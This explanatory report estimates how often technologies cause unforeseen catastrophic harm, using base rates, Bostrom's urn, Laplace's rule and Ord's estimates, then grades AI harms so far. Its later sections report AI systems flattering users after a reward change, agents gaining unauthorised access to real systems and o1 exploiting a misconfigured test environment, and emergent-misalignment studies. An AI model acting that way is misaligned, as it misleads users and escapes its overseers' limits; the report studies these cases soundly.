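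Steinhardt also claims that no technology has ever caused a catastrophe in his strict sense, so newness alone can't raise a technology's risk far above the base rate. The technological disasters he considered adding to his data all had much smaller death tolls. He argues that a cause can reach the whole world only if it starts at that scale, as a change in climate does, or has some way to spread. Germs spread by copying themselves and armies spread because people coordinate, but most products do neither. He thinks AI may be an exception, since software can copy itself and AI systems could learn to coordinate in very large groups. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 percent chance of a 10-percent catastrophe within 25 years, based on his own judgement rather than the count.

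### Slow harms, ships and Covid

Steinhardt's claim is roughly right for modern technologies and fast catastrophes, but the answer changes if we also count deaths that accumulate slowly. His sources make it hard for harms from a technology to appear, because Wikipedia lists wars, famines and epidemics as events with names and dates. Lead poisoning has no start date and nobody has named it as an event, so it isn't on any of the lists.

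| Threshold | Has a technology reached it in one event? | Has one reached it slowly? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | Yes, the atomic bombs of 1945 | Yes, asbestos does every year |
| 10 million deaths | Only if Covid came from a laboratory | Yes, including cars, lead and cigarettes |
| 1% of humanity in a decade (now about 80 million) | Not in modern times | Cigarettes come close, and lead might |
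| 10% of humanity in a decade | No | No |

Cigarettes kill more than 7 million people a year by the World Health Organization's count, or over 70 million in a decade. The earlier estimates of lead deaths imply between 8.5 million and just over 80 million in a decade.

Most of these slow harms were not surprises in the strict sense, but global warming was a surprise when coal-fired electricity spread. If warming costs the world economy 1 percent of its output each year, the damage passes 10 trillion dollars in about nine years. So at least one hazard that began as a surprise has probably become catastrophic or soon will. The damage has grown slowly enough for scientists to identify the cause while most of it was still to come.

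Ocean-going ships, a much older technology, may be an exception even for fast catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that they devastated the peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them. Smallpox reached Mexico by ship in 1520 and killed an estimated 5 to 8 million people within about a year, more than 1 percent of humanity. No doctor of the time knew that germs existed, so this was a grade A surprise. Steinhardt's method would reasonably class the deaths as an epidemic, but the epidemic could not have happened without the ships.

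Covid may be a more recent case. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that it may have killed more than 25 million people, and that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. If it did, a line of research caused catastrophic harm within a few years, though it killed only about 0.3 percent of humanity. Biologists had warned about laboratory escapes for years, so the grade would be C.

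Without large cases, we can extrapolate from smaller ones. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how researchers have done this for solar flares, influenza and biological attacks by assuming that event sizes follow a fixed mathematical pattern. Suppose that unforeseen harms from technology follow Zipf's law, so that harms ten times as large are a tenth as frequent. About 4 in 20 major technologies caused unforeseen harm at the level of 100,000 deaths. A toll of 80 million is 800 times as large, so about one major technology in 4,000 would reach it.

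That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that harms from technology follow Zipf's law. Even Steinhardt's catastrophes stop following it below 1 percent. Events that killed at least 0.1 percent happened 0.08 times a year, while the law predicts 0.2. Someone who used the law to extrapolate from the observed rate would have underestimated the rate of catastrophes that killed at least 1 percent by a factor of 2.5.

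### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can't put balls back, because nobody knows how to un-invent something. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom thinks this is because "we have just been lucky", not because anyone was careful.

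His main example is the atomic bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew that a bomb would need such materials when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If it had been possible to make one from glass, metal and a battery, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long.

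The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

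Most of the black balls Bostrom describes would be dangerous even if everyone knew the risks. Some would make mass killing easy, some would reward whichever country attacked first, and others would resemble fossil fuels, which do great damage only because so many people use them. Only one of his types depends on surprise. It is a technology with a hidden risk, which people would adopt in good faith even if they cooperated perfectly. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but their analysis could contain a mistake, as the calculations for the Castle Bravo test did. The absence of black balls is therefore evidence about danger from technology in general, and unforeseen danger is only part of that.

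In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove and that the urn is a very crude model of invention. Engineers build on existing technologies, so the order of inventions is far from random. He proposes mapping which technologies lead to which, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares the map to a mechanic's mental picture of a car, which can be useful without including every part. The analogy is weak for surprises, because a mechanic has seen thousands of cars break down. Ćirković himself raises a similar difficulty, that an invention nobody has predicted probably has only a faint connection to present knowledge.

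Another problem with the urn analogy is that each new technology can make later ones more or less dangerous. Vaccines make a new germ less dangerous, while cheap DNA synthesis makes one easier to create. The chance of drawing a black ball could therefore rise or fall over time, but the simplest calculation assumes that it is constant.

### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from a run of past trials, even if the event has never happened. Applied to the urn, his rule assumes that every draw has the same unknown probability *p* of being black. It also assumes that, before the first draw, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of drawing no black ball in *n* draws is (1 − p)ⁿ for a known *p*, so the average over all values of *p* is:

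∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of no black ball in *n* + *m* draws is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are clean, given that the first *n* were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is 1 minus this:

m/(n + m + 1)

To use the formula, we have to decide what counts as a draw. A published toy model includes four options, which give these results for the next century.

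| One draw is | Past draws (n) | Next century (m) | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year, starting when farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year, starting in 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, starting in 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| A billion dollars of world output, starting in 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

All four rows use the same evidence, that no black ball has appeared. They differ only in the amount of invention assumed for the next century compared with the past. When *n* and *m* are large, the formula is close to m/(n + m), the share of all draws, past and future, that fall in the next century. The last row gives 90 percent because it is based on economic growth of 2 percent a year, at which the economy would produce nearly ten times as much in the next hundred years as it has since 1750. The result is a forecast of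 growth and contains no information about whether any particular technology is dangerous.

The same method would have done badly in the past. In 1900, somebody who knew how much the economy would grow would have calculated a nearly 90 percent chance of a black ball in the twentieth century, and none came. One miss doesn't refute the method, especially since there might have been nobody left to notice if the forecast had been right. But Steinhardt also considered measuring time by economic growth and doubts that it fits his data. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so on that measure catastrophes should have become much more frequent in recent decades, but the period since 1950 has been unusually calm.

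Engler and Fischer (2024) also start from Bostrom's urn in *Drawing blanks and winning*. They argue that if Bostrom is right, somebody needs to assess the risk of global catastrophe from invention. Doing so with an urn model requires assumptions about how fast people draw and what the urn might contain, and the absence of a catastrophe so far does little to test either assumption.

Researchers can get very different estimates from the same simple model, even when they have relevant data. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of such risks and describe two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza. The two teams' estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

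### What if the urn has no black balls?

Laplace's rule also implies that a black ball will certainly appear if people keep drawing for long enough, because its starting assumption, or prior, gives no probability to *p* being exactly zero. Someone who thinks the urn may contain no black balls should use a different prior.

Let *q* be the probability, before any draws, that there are no black balls, and keep the uniform prior for the remaining 1 − q. The chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws becomes:

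(1 − q) × m / [(n + m + 1)(1 + qn)]

With years since 1750 as the draws, the results are as follows.

| Prior chance of no black balls (q) | Chance of one in the next century |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

A modest change in the prior therefore has a very large effect, and there is no good way to choose between 1 and 50 percent. Beard and colleagues make a similar point about existential risk in general. In most sciences the prior hardly matters because researchers keep updating it with new data, but data on existential risk are so scarce that the prior largely determines the estimate.

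The new prior also creates a problem, because its result depends heavily on how much output counts as one draw. With *q* at 50 percent, the chance is about one in 4 million if a draw is a billion dollars of output and one in 4,000 if it is a trillion. Under the original rule, the size of a draw makes almost no difference.

This happens because the uniform prior gives a 90 percent chance of destruction per draw the same weight as a 1 percent chance. That is already pessimistic if each draw is a year, and it is absurd if each draw is a billion dollars of output, which the world now produces about every five minutes. After millions of draws without a black ball, nearly all the values of *p* to which the uniform prior gave weight are extremely implausible, so almost all the probability moves to the hypothesis that there are no black balls. A more sensible prior would give most of its weight to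 very small values of *p* from the start, but someone would have to choose how small without being able to determine it from the record.

If the risk of a technological global catastrophe had been 1 percent a year since 1750, civilisation would have had only an 8 percent chance of avoiding one until now. At 0.1 percent a year the chance would have been 78 percent, and at one in a million almost 100 percent. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore fairly strong evidence against a constant risk of 1 percent a year or more, but it is little help in choosing between the two lower levels.

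Even that conclusion applies only to the past. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that the small number of people who have used biology for mass killing is reassuring only while few people have the means. If a hundred times as many people could do it, we could infer very little from the track record about what would happen next.

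### Do survivors underestimate the risk?

No one can look back on a disaster that killed everyone, because no one would have survived it. In 2010 Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes survivors underestimate the risk of such disasters.

Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in each period and leaves humanity only a 10 percent chance of survival. Humanity rarely survives many eruptions, so survivors tend to look back on unusually quiet histories. They should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven, which understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom had gone further, arguing that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long does not rule out disasters that sterilise a typical part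 of the universe every thousand years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors do not need to correct the eruption rate they observe. He accepts that survivors tend to see few eruptions, but thinks the shadow argument neglects that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. He shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that each eruption kills everyone with 90 percent probability, and that a geologist in the 22nd generation finds traces of two eruptions. She wants to know whether eruptions happen in one generation out of 2 or one out of 11. Humanity is about 79,000 times as likely to last 22 generations at the lower rate. If it does last that long, exactly two eruptions are about 15 times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that the shadow argument emphasises. Together, these two ratios mean that the evidence favours the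 lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. She would get the same odds if she saw a coin land heads twice in 22 tosses and compared the same two rates for heads.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence does not depend on what happens here. Unlike the geologist, the Martian could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. But they have the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas's opponents have to explain why the two should reach different conclusions, and it is hard to see why they should. This makes his argument persuasive, although he acknowledges that it relies on a disputed view about how people should reason from their own existence.

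The shadow argument is stronger if many planets are inhabited. Robert Wiblin suggested to Ord that if thousands of planets had people, some populations would survive however high the risk was, and the survivors would all conclude that it was low. Ord replied that if the risk were high, most people who asked the question would live early in their species' history, whereas humans have been around for 2,000 centuries. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, objected that a young species might not yet be clever enough to ask. Her objection matters much less for the risk from modern technology, since people in 1800 or 1900 were capable of asking.

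The shadow hides only disasters that leave nobody to study them. A technology that killed 1 percent of humanity, or even 15 percent, would have left billions of witnesses and plenty of records, so the lack of such cases is evidence whether or not Thomas is right. Survivors can also observe near misses such as the ozone hole. Beard and colleagues cite the risk modeller Gordon Woo, who argues that analysts should sometimes include near misses because very rare events are under-represented in historical data.

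### Ord's 1 in 30

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives the best-known estimate of the risk from unknown hazards. It puts the chance that an unforeseen human-made risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a lasting dystopia. This is far more severe than a fast catastrophe, and neither the Second World War nor the 1918 influenza came close to it.

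Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6. He attributes most of it to AI, at 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30. According to Fodor (2020), a critical review of Ord's book, unforeseen risks and a category called "other" make up most of the rest.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the figures in his table, including the 1 in 30, are his own subjective estimates and that readers need not find them compelling. He included them because he felt it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. The estimates account for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce these risks. If the world mostly went on ignoring the risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3.

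In the same interview he made a remark about natural risks that could help to justify a high figure for unknown ones. Scientists found many of the known natural threats only in the last hundred years. They confirmed that asteroids make impact craters only in 1960, and linked an asteroid to the death of the dinosaurs in 1980. He saw no particular sign that such discoveries were coming to an end. He then argued that because humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries, the total natural risk, including from threats nobody has found yet, is less than about 1 in 2,000 per century. This argument does not apply to human-made risks, most of which are far too recent.

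If people keep discovering human-made hazards too, there are probably more to come. But the pace of discovery doesn't show how deadly those hazards would be. Ord put seven of the ten risks he could name at 1 in 1,000 or lower. It would take more than thirty hazards at that level to reach 1 in 30. He more likely expects one or two as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), the researcher Michael Aird was surprised that Ord rated unforeseen risks about 33 times as high as nuclear war or climate change. He had no firm view on whether the figure was too high or too low. He objected more strongly to Ord's claim that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", because he thought that even the order of magnitude was uncertain. One reader replied that rounding to the nearest power of ten implies a factor of about 3.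 That may explain where the number came from, but not why Ord should be confident that he has the right power of ten.

Ord returned to the subject in a 2024 talk but gave no new estimate for unforeseen risks. He discussed climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and concluded that none of the four risk estimates had changed very much.

Laplace's rule, applied to the years since 1750, also gives about 1 in 30 if the prior chance of no black balls is 3 percent, though this estimate includes foreseen dangers. A prior of 1 percent gives 1 in 12 and a prior of 30 percent gives about 1 in 400, so the match with Ord's figure doesn't support it. The record doesn't support it either. If the risk had been 1 in 30 per century since 1750, the chance of getting this far without an existential catastrophe would have been 92 percent. At 1 in 3,000 per century, it would have been 99.9 percent.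 The clean record therefore shifts the odds towards the lower risk by a factor of only 1.09.

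## Were the harms of AI so far foreseen?

People foresaw most of the harms that general-purpose AI had done by December 2026, but usually only in outline. Years in advance, researchers had named the general category of five of the six problems described below. For four of those five, they had also described the mechanism before the AI systems responsible came into wide use. The sixth problem, called emergent misalignment, surprised almost everyone. None of the six has clearly reached the threshold for serious harm.

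### Three earlier lists

Three lists from 2016 to 2021 are fair tests of foresight, because researchers finished them before ChatGPT came out.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five problems that could lead to accidents, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (side effects), or hide a mess so that the office counts as clean (reward hacking). It might throw away people's belongings because it can't keep asking the owners (oversight), or try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). It might also apply habits learned in the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

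*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered deliberate misuse over only about the next five years, to early 2023. It left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers.

The longest of the three, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), is by a team mostly at the AI company DeepMind. They listed 21 risks, from hate speech to lost jobs, and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They left out abilities they thought were several years away, and said they had probably missed risks that take time to become visible. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a much larger catalogue, started from their categories.

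The main record of actual AI harms is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counted more than 1,200 incidents since the database opened in November 2020, including 279 added in 2025 by the time of writing. The database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents striking cases. It also misses gradual harms, such as the effect of AI companions on friendships.

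### Cloned voices and faces

Brundage and colleagues correctly expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech and to automate the writing of personalised scam emails. In 2019 a fraudster apparently used a cloned voice to defraud a British energy firm of €220,000. In 2024 criminals took about $25 million from the engineering company Arup after an employee joined a video call in which the other participants were fake. Hoffmann also describes state-backed hackers from four countries using ChatGPT for phishing, and criminals using it to write malware. Weidinger and colleagues had listed fraud and malicious code as anticipated risks in 2021.

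Other parts of the 2018 forecast were less accurate. The researchers predicted what the technology would be able to do better than how people would want to use it. Nobody attacked with a swarm of thousands of tiny drones in the five years the forecast covered. The report also put manipulated video under political security, whereas Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving fake sexual images, overwhelmingly of women and girls. People had started swapping actresses' faces into pornography in late 2017, a few months before the report came out.

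Fraud by impersonation is a clear grade C, because the warning named the harm and the method.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

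OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model in training when users clicked "thumbs up". This probably taught the model to agree more, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The change also weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Sycophancy falls under reward hacking in the 2016 list, and later research was much more specific. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found flattery in five leading AI assistants and showed that human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that under the company's own guidelines its models were not supposed to be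 sycophantic.

Even so, OpenAI did not test for flattery before the launch. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on its other tests and on a small trial in which users liked the model. This case is grade C. The warnings were easier to check than those about leaded gasoline, because a test would have taken days instead of decades.

Nobody had predicted how much the flattery would matter. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. It says that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery that would be a nuisance in feedback on a poem is dangerous when a user has decided to stop taking medication.

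### Delusions

In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, warned that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that a chatbot's replies are so realistic that users easily feel there is a person at the other end, and that its hidden workings leave room for paranoid explanations. *Chatbots and delusions* says the warning was speculation at the time but that evidence has since supported it.

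Evidence that chatbots harm people with mental illness is still limited. Østergaard's team searched the notes of psychiatric patients in one Danish region and found 38 for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often stronger delusions. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* puts the number of patients at around 54,000, which makes the rate about 7 in 10,000. That is probably an undercount, because many doctors would not have asked about chatbots. But patients may also turn to chatbots because they are already becoming ill, which makes it hard to establish cause, as it is in research on social media.

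*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven papers on "AI psychosis", six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional ideas and found that the chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard is "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, but he adds that his opinion is no substitute for testing this.

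OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is weak evidence that chatbots cause either condition. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3 percent of people, so a group of 800 million would include more than 2 million people with the illness even if chatbots had no effect.

The hazard was grade B when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Psychiatrists had known for decades that patients work radio and television into their delusions, so somebody could have asked whether they would do the same with chatbots. The hazard became grade C nine months later, when Østergaard published his warning. He was right to worry, but he may not have identified the main mechanism. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a person's existing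 vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and invented facts. Østergaard's warning was more about the illusion of corresponding with a human.

### Companions

The warning about emotional reliance is much older. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He wrote in 1976 that short exposure to such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant the belief that the program understood them, so he was warning about attachment more than psychosis.

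Weidinger and colleagues were more specific, predicting that people would trust human-like chatbots too much, use them for psychotherapy and tell them secrets that companies could exploit, for instance to build addictive products. They classed these risks as anticipated and mentioned "companionship agents" as a likely future product.

In a 2025 survey by the campaign group Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists emotional dependence among the harms researchers have described. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business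 School and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, at least for a while. Several families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots.

This case is grade C, and its gap between warning and wide use is one of the longest of any case so far. Weizenbaum was right about how people would react, but a regulator who acted on his book in 1976 would have had nothing to regulate for about forty years.

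### Agents on real websites

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing the web or running code. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their agents had taken unrequested actions on other organisations' systems.

Anthropic said in July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October the company reported more incidents, in which models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have or got round restrictions on public data. It considered these less severe than some earlier ones, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

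In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of agents going rogue, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). These reports are the best evidence available, but they are incomplete. Another case became public only because Reuters reported it (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

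Amodei and colleagues foresaw this hazard in their 2016 list. They expected side effects and unsafe exploration to get worse as AI systems became more autonomous, because a system that acts directly can do harm that people have no chance to correct. Developers also had a specific warning from one of their own tests. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model, given a hacking exercise whose target computer failed to start, found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. The hazard was therefore already grade C when companies began selling agents widely in 2025.

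### Insecure code and general malice

Emergent misalignment is the best example of a surprise. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further for a particular job. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a few selected questions about unrelated subjects, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The team also trained a model on the same code in conversations where the user had asked for insecure examples for a class. That model behaved normally, so the code alone was not enough to cause the effect.

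The team had found this by accident. Before publishing, they asked experts to predict such results in a preregistered survey. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts failed to predict the result. This is better evidence of surprise than exists for asbestos or CFCs, because the experts were asked before they knew the answer. For asbestos and CFCs, historians can only search the archives for warnings, and they may miss some.

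Other teams have reproduced the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models at OpenAI on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers could undo the damage from training a model on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples.

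The size of the effect varies a lot. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that the worst of the original openly available models misbehaved only 6 percent of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that such rates depend on the questions and who judges the answers, and that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes a very quick recovery, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers, so the cure may be less reliable than it looks.

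*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the effect is mysterious. The researchers measured how close 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representations. Closer questions got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation between distance and malice of −0.73. Changing the format of the training examples, but not their content, also changed how strong the effect was. This is good evidence that the effect follows rules. But it shows which questions will get bad answers once we know that the effect exists, and in 2023 nobody knew that it did.

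Distributional shift is the only item on the 2016 list that might cover this, and it is broad enough to cover almost any failure in an unfamiliar situation, so the grade is B. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its chat models since 2023, and anyone with a few thousand examples of bad code could have run the experiment. This is a hazard, but so far it is not known to have harmed anyone outside the laboratory.

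### Is AI the most forewarned technology in history?

AI has probably come with more warnings than any other technology, since researchers have catalogued well over a thousand AI risks. The table shows whether the warnings were also specific and early. The last column is a rough judgement of the chance that each problem had done serious harm by December 2026.

| Problem | Category named | Mechanism named | Grade at wide use | Chance that it was serious |
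|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by impersonation | 2018 | 2018 | C (2022) | 20% |
| Flattery in the GPT-4o update | 2016 | 2023 | C (2025) | Under 1% |
| Delusions | 2021 | 2023 | B (2022) | 3% |
| Reliance on companions | 1976 | 2021 | C (2022) | 10% |
| Unintended actions by agents | 2016 | 2024 | C (2025) | Under 1% |
| Emergent misalignment | – | – | B (2023) | Under 1% |

Four of the six AI problems (67 percent) were grade C when wide use began. Of the fourteen engineering achievements with a candidate for a large harm, six to nine (43 to 64 percent) were grade C or D. The share is slightly higher for AI, but six cases are far too few for the difference to mean much. The cases are also not a random sample, since emergent misalignment is on the list because it was a surprise, and the others because they made news.

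The harms of nuclear weapons were arguably foreseen as well as those of AI. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and in June 1945, before anybody had used one, a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned of a nuclear arms race. Their warning was more specific about the event and its timing than anything in the three AI lists. Brundage and colleagues came closest by giving a five-year horizon, but they did not estimate how many people would lose money or how much they would lose. Despite all the warnings about nuclear weapons, nobody thought of nuclear winter for decades.

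The three lists also contain many harms that have not happened. Some of those warnings may be false alarms, some may be early, and some may have led developers to prevent the harm. So the table can show how often observed problems had been warned about, but not how often warnings about AI are right.

### Have any of these harms been serious?

Fraud is the harm most likely to have reached the threshold. The definition of catastrophic harm treats 10 trillion dollars of damage as equivalent to 10 million deaths, so the threshold of 100,000 deaths is equivalent to 100 billion dollars. Estimates of worldwide losses to scams run to several hundred billion dollars a year, although they rely on surveys and vary widely. If AI had added 5 percent to losses of 400 billion dollars a year for four years, it would have caused 80 billion dollars of losses, just short of the threshold. But most scams work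 without AI, and nobody has measured its share of the losses.

Like social media, reliance on AI companions could do serious harm through a small effect on a very large number of people. If chatbots lowered the mood of 800 million users as much as Facebook seems to lower its own users' mood, the harm would reach the threshold in about five years. There is no good evidence yet that they do, and they may help some lonely people.

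Delusions are far worse for each person but affect many fewer people. Suppose that 2.8 million ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania over a year, five times the number in a single week, and that chatbots cause or worsen a tenth of those cases. If each person in that tenth loses a fifth of a healthy year, the total loss is 56,000 healthy years annually. At that rate, it would take about fifty years to reach 3 million healthy years, the equivalent of 100,000 deaths.

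Military AI may have contributed to more deaths than all six problems combined. Hoffmann cites reports that armies have used AI-enabled systems in recent conflicts involving Ukraine and Israel. But she classes such weapons as "harm by design", which makes them grade D.

All these estimates cover only about four years of wide use. If AI were causing harm as slowly as asbestos did, for example by making children worse at learning to write or reason, it would hardly show up in the data yet.

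## Is general-purpose AI more likely to surprise than earlier technologies?

General-purpose AI is probably somewhat more likely than earlier major technologies to cause serious harm that nobody foresees. It has more uses than most of them had, and it is spreading widely in less time than many harms take to appear. But its makers can withdraw a faulty model within hours, and researchers were studying its dangers long before most people had used it. A rough estimate is a one in three chance, compared with one in five for the twenty engineering achievements. The estimate for AI depends heavily on which past cases it most resembles.

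### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that once people can see the need, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. A technology's effects depend on what people build with it and how they change their habits around it, so nobody can observe them all in a laboratory. By the time they are visible, companies have built factories and customers rely on the product.

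CFCs fit this description well, but leaded gasoline doesn't, because Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson saw the need for change in 1925, when the fuel was off the market and change was still fairly easy. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out, which are to keep regulation flexible or to predict early where a technology might lead. Both are harder when technology moves faster than the law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. Most people did learn of them that way, but researchers had described several of the mechanisms in advance.

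In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson compares Collingridge's dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it less disabling than it sounds. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest example, yet civilian reactors have killed few people. Parson argues that this is because a few competent organisations run the reactors with several layers of protection, and can prevent most disasters even if they can't predict each one. He also concludes that "difficulty and delay" are more closely tied to new causal mechanisms of harm than to new technologies. His examples include smog, acid rain and pesticides that build up in body fat.

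This conclusion comes from Parson's reading of prominent cases, not from a count, and it is about how hard a risk is to manage once found. But it suggests that surprises come from unknown kinds of harm, which a company can miss even after testing a new product for every known kind.

### How AI compares with the hardest cases

Parson thinks societies handle three kinds of risk badly. The first is risk from new mechanisms. The second is harm that depends mainly on how people respond to a technology, such as crashes caused by drivers using smartphones. The third is risk from technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. Parson puts AI in this third group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

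The label "AI" is loose. The linguist Emily Bender (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) points out that it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. General-purpose AI is a narrower category, but even a single chatbot can draft a will, tutor a child and look for bugs in a bank's software. A regulator who writes one rule for all of these will probably regulate some of them badly.

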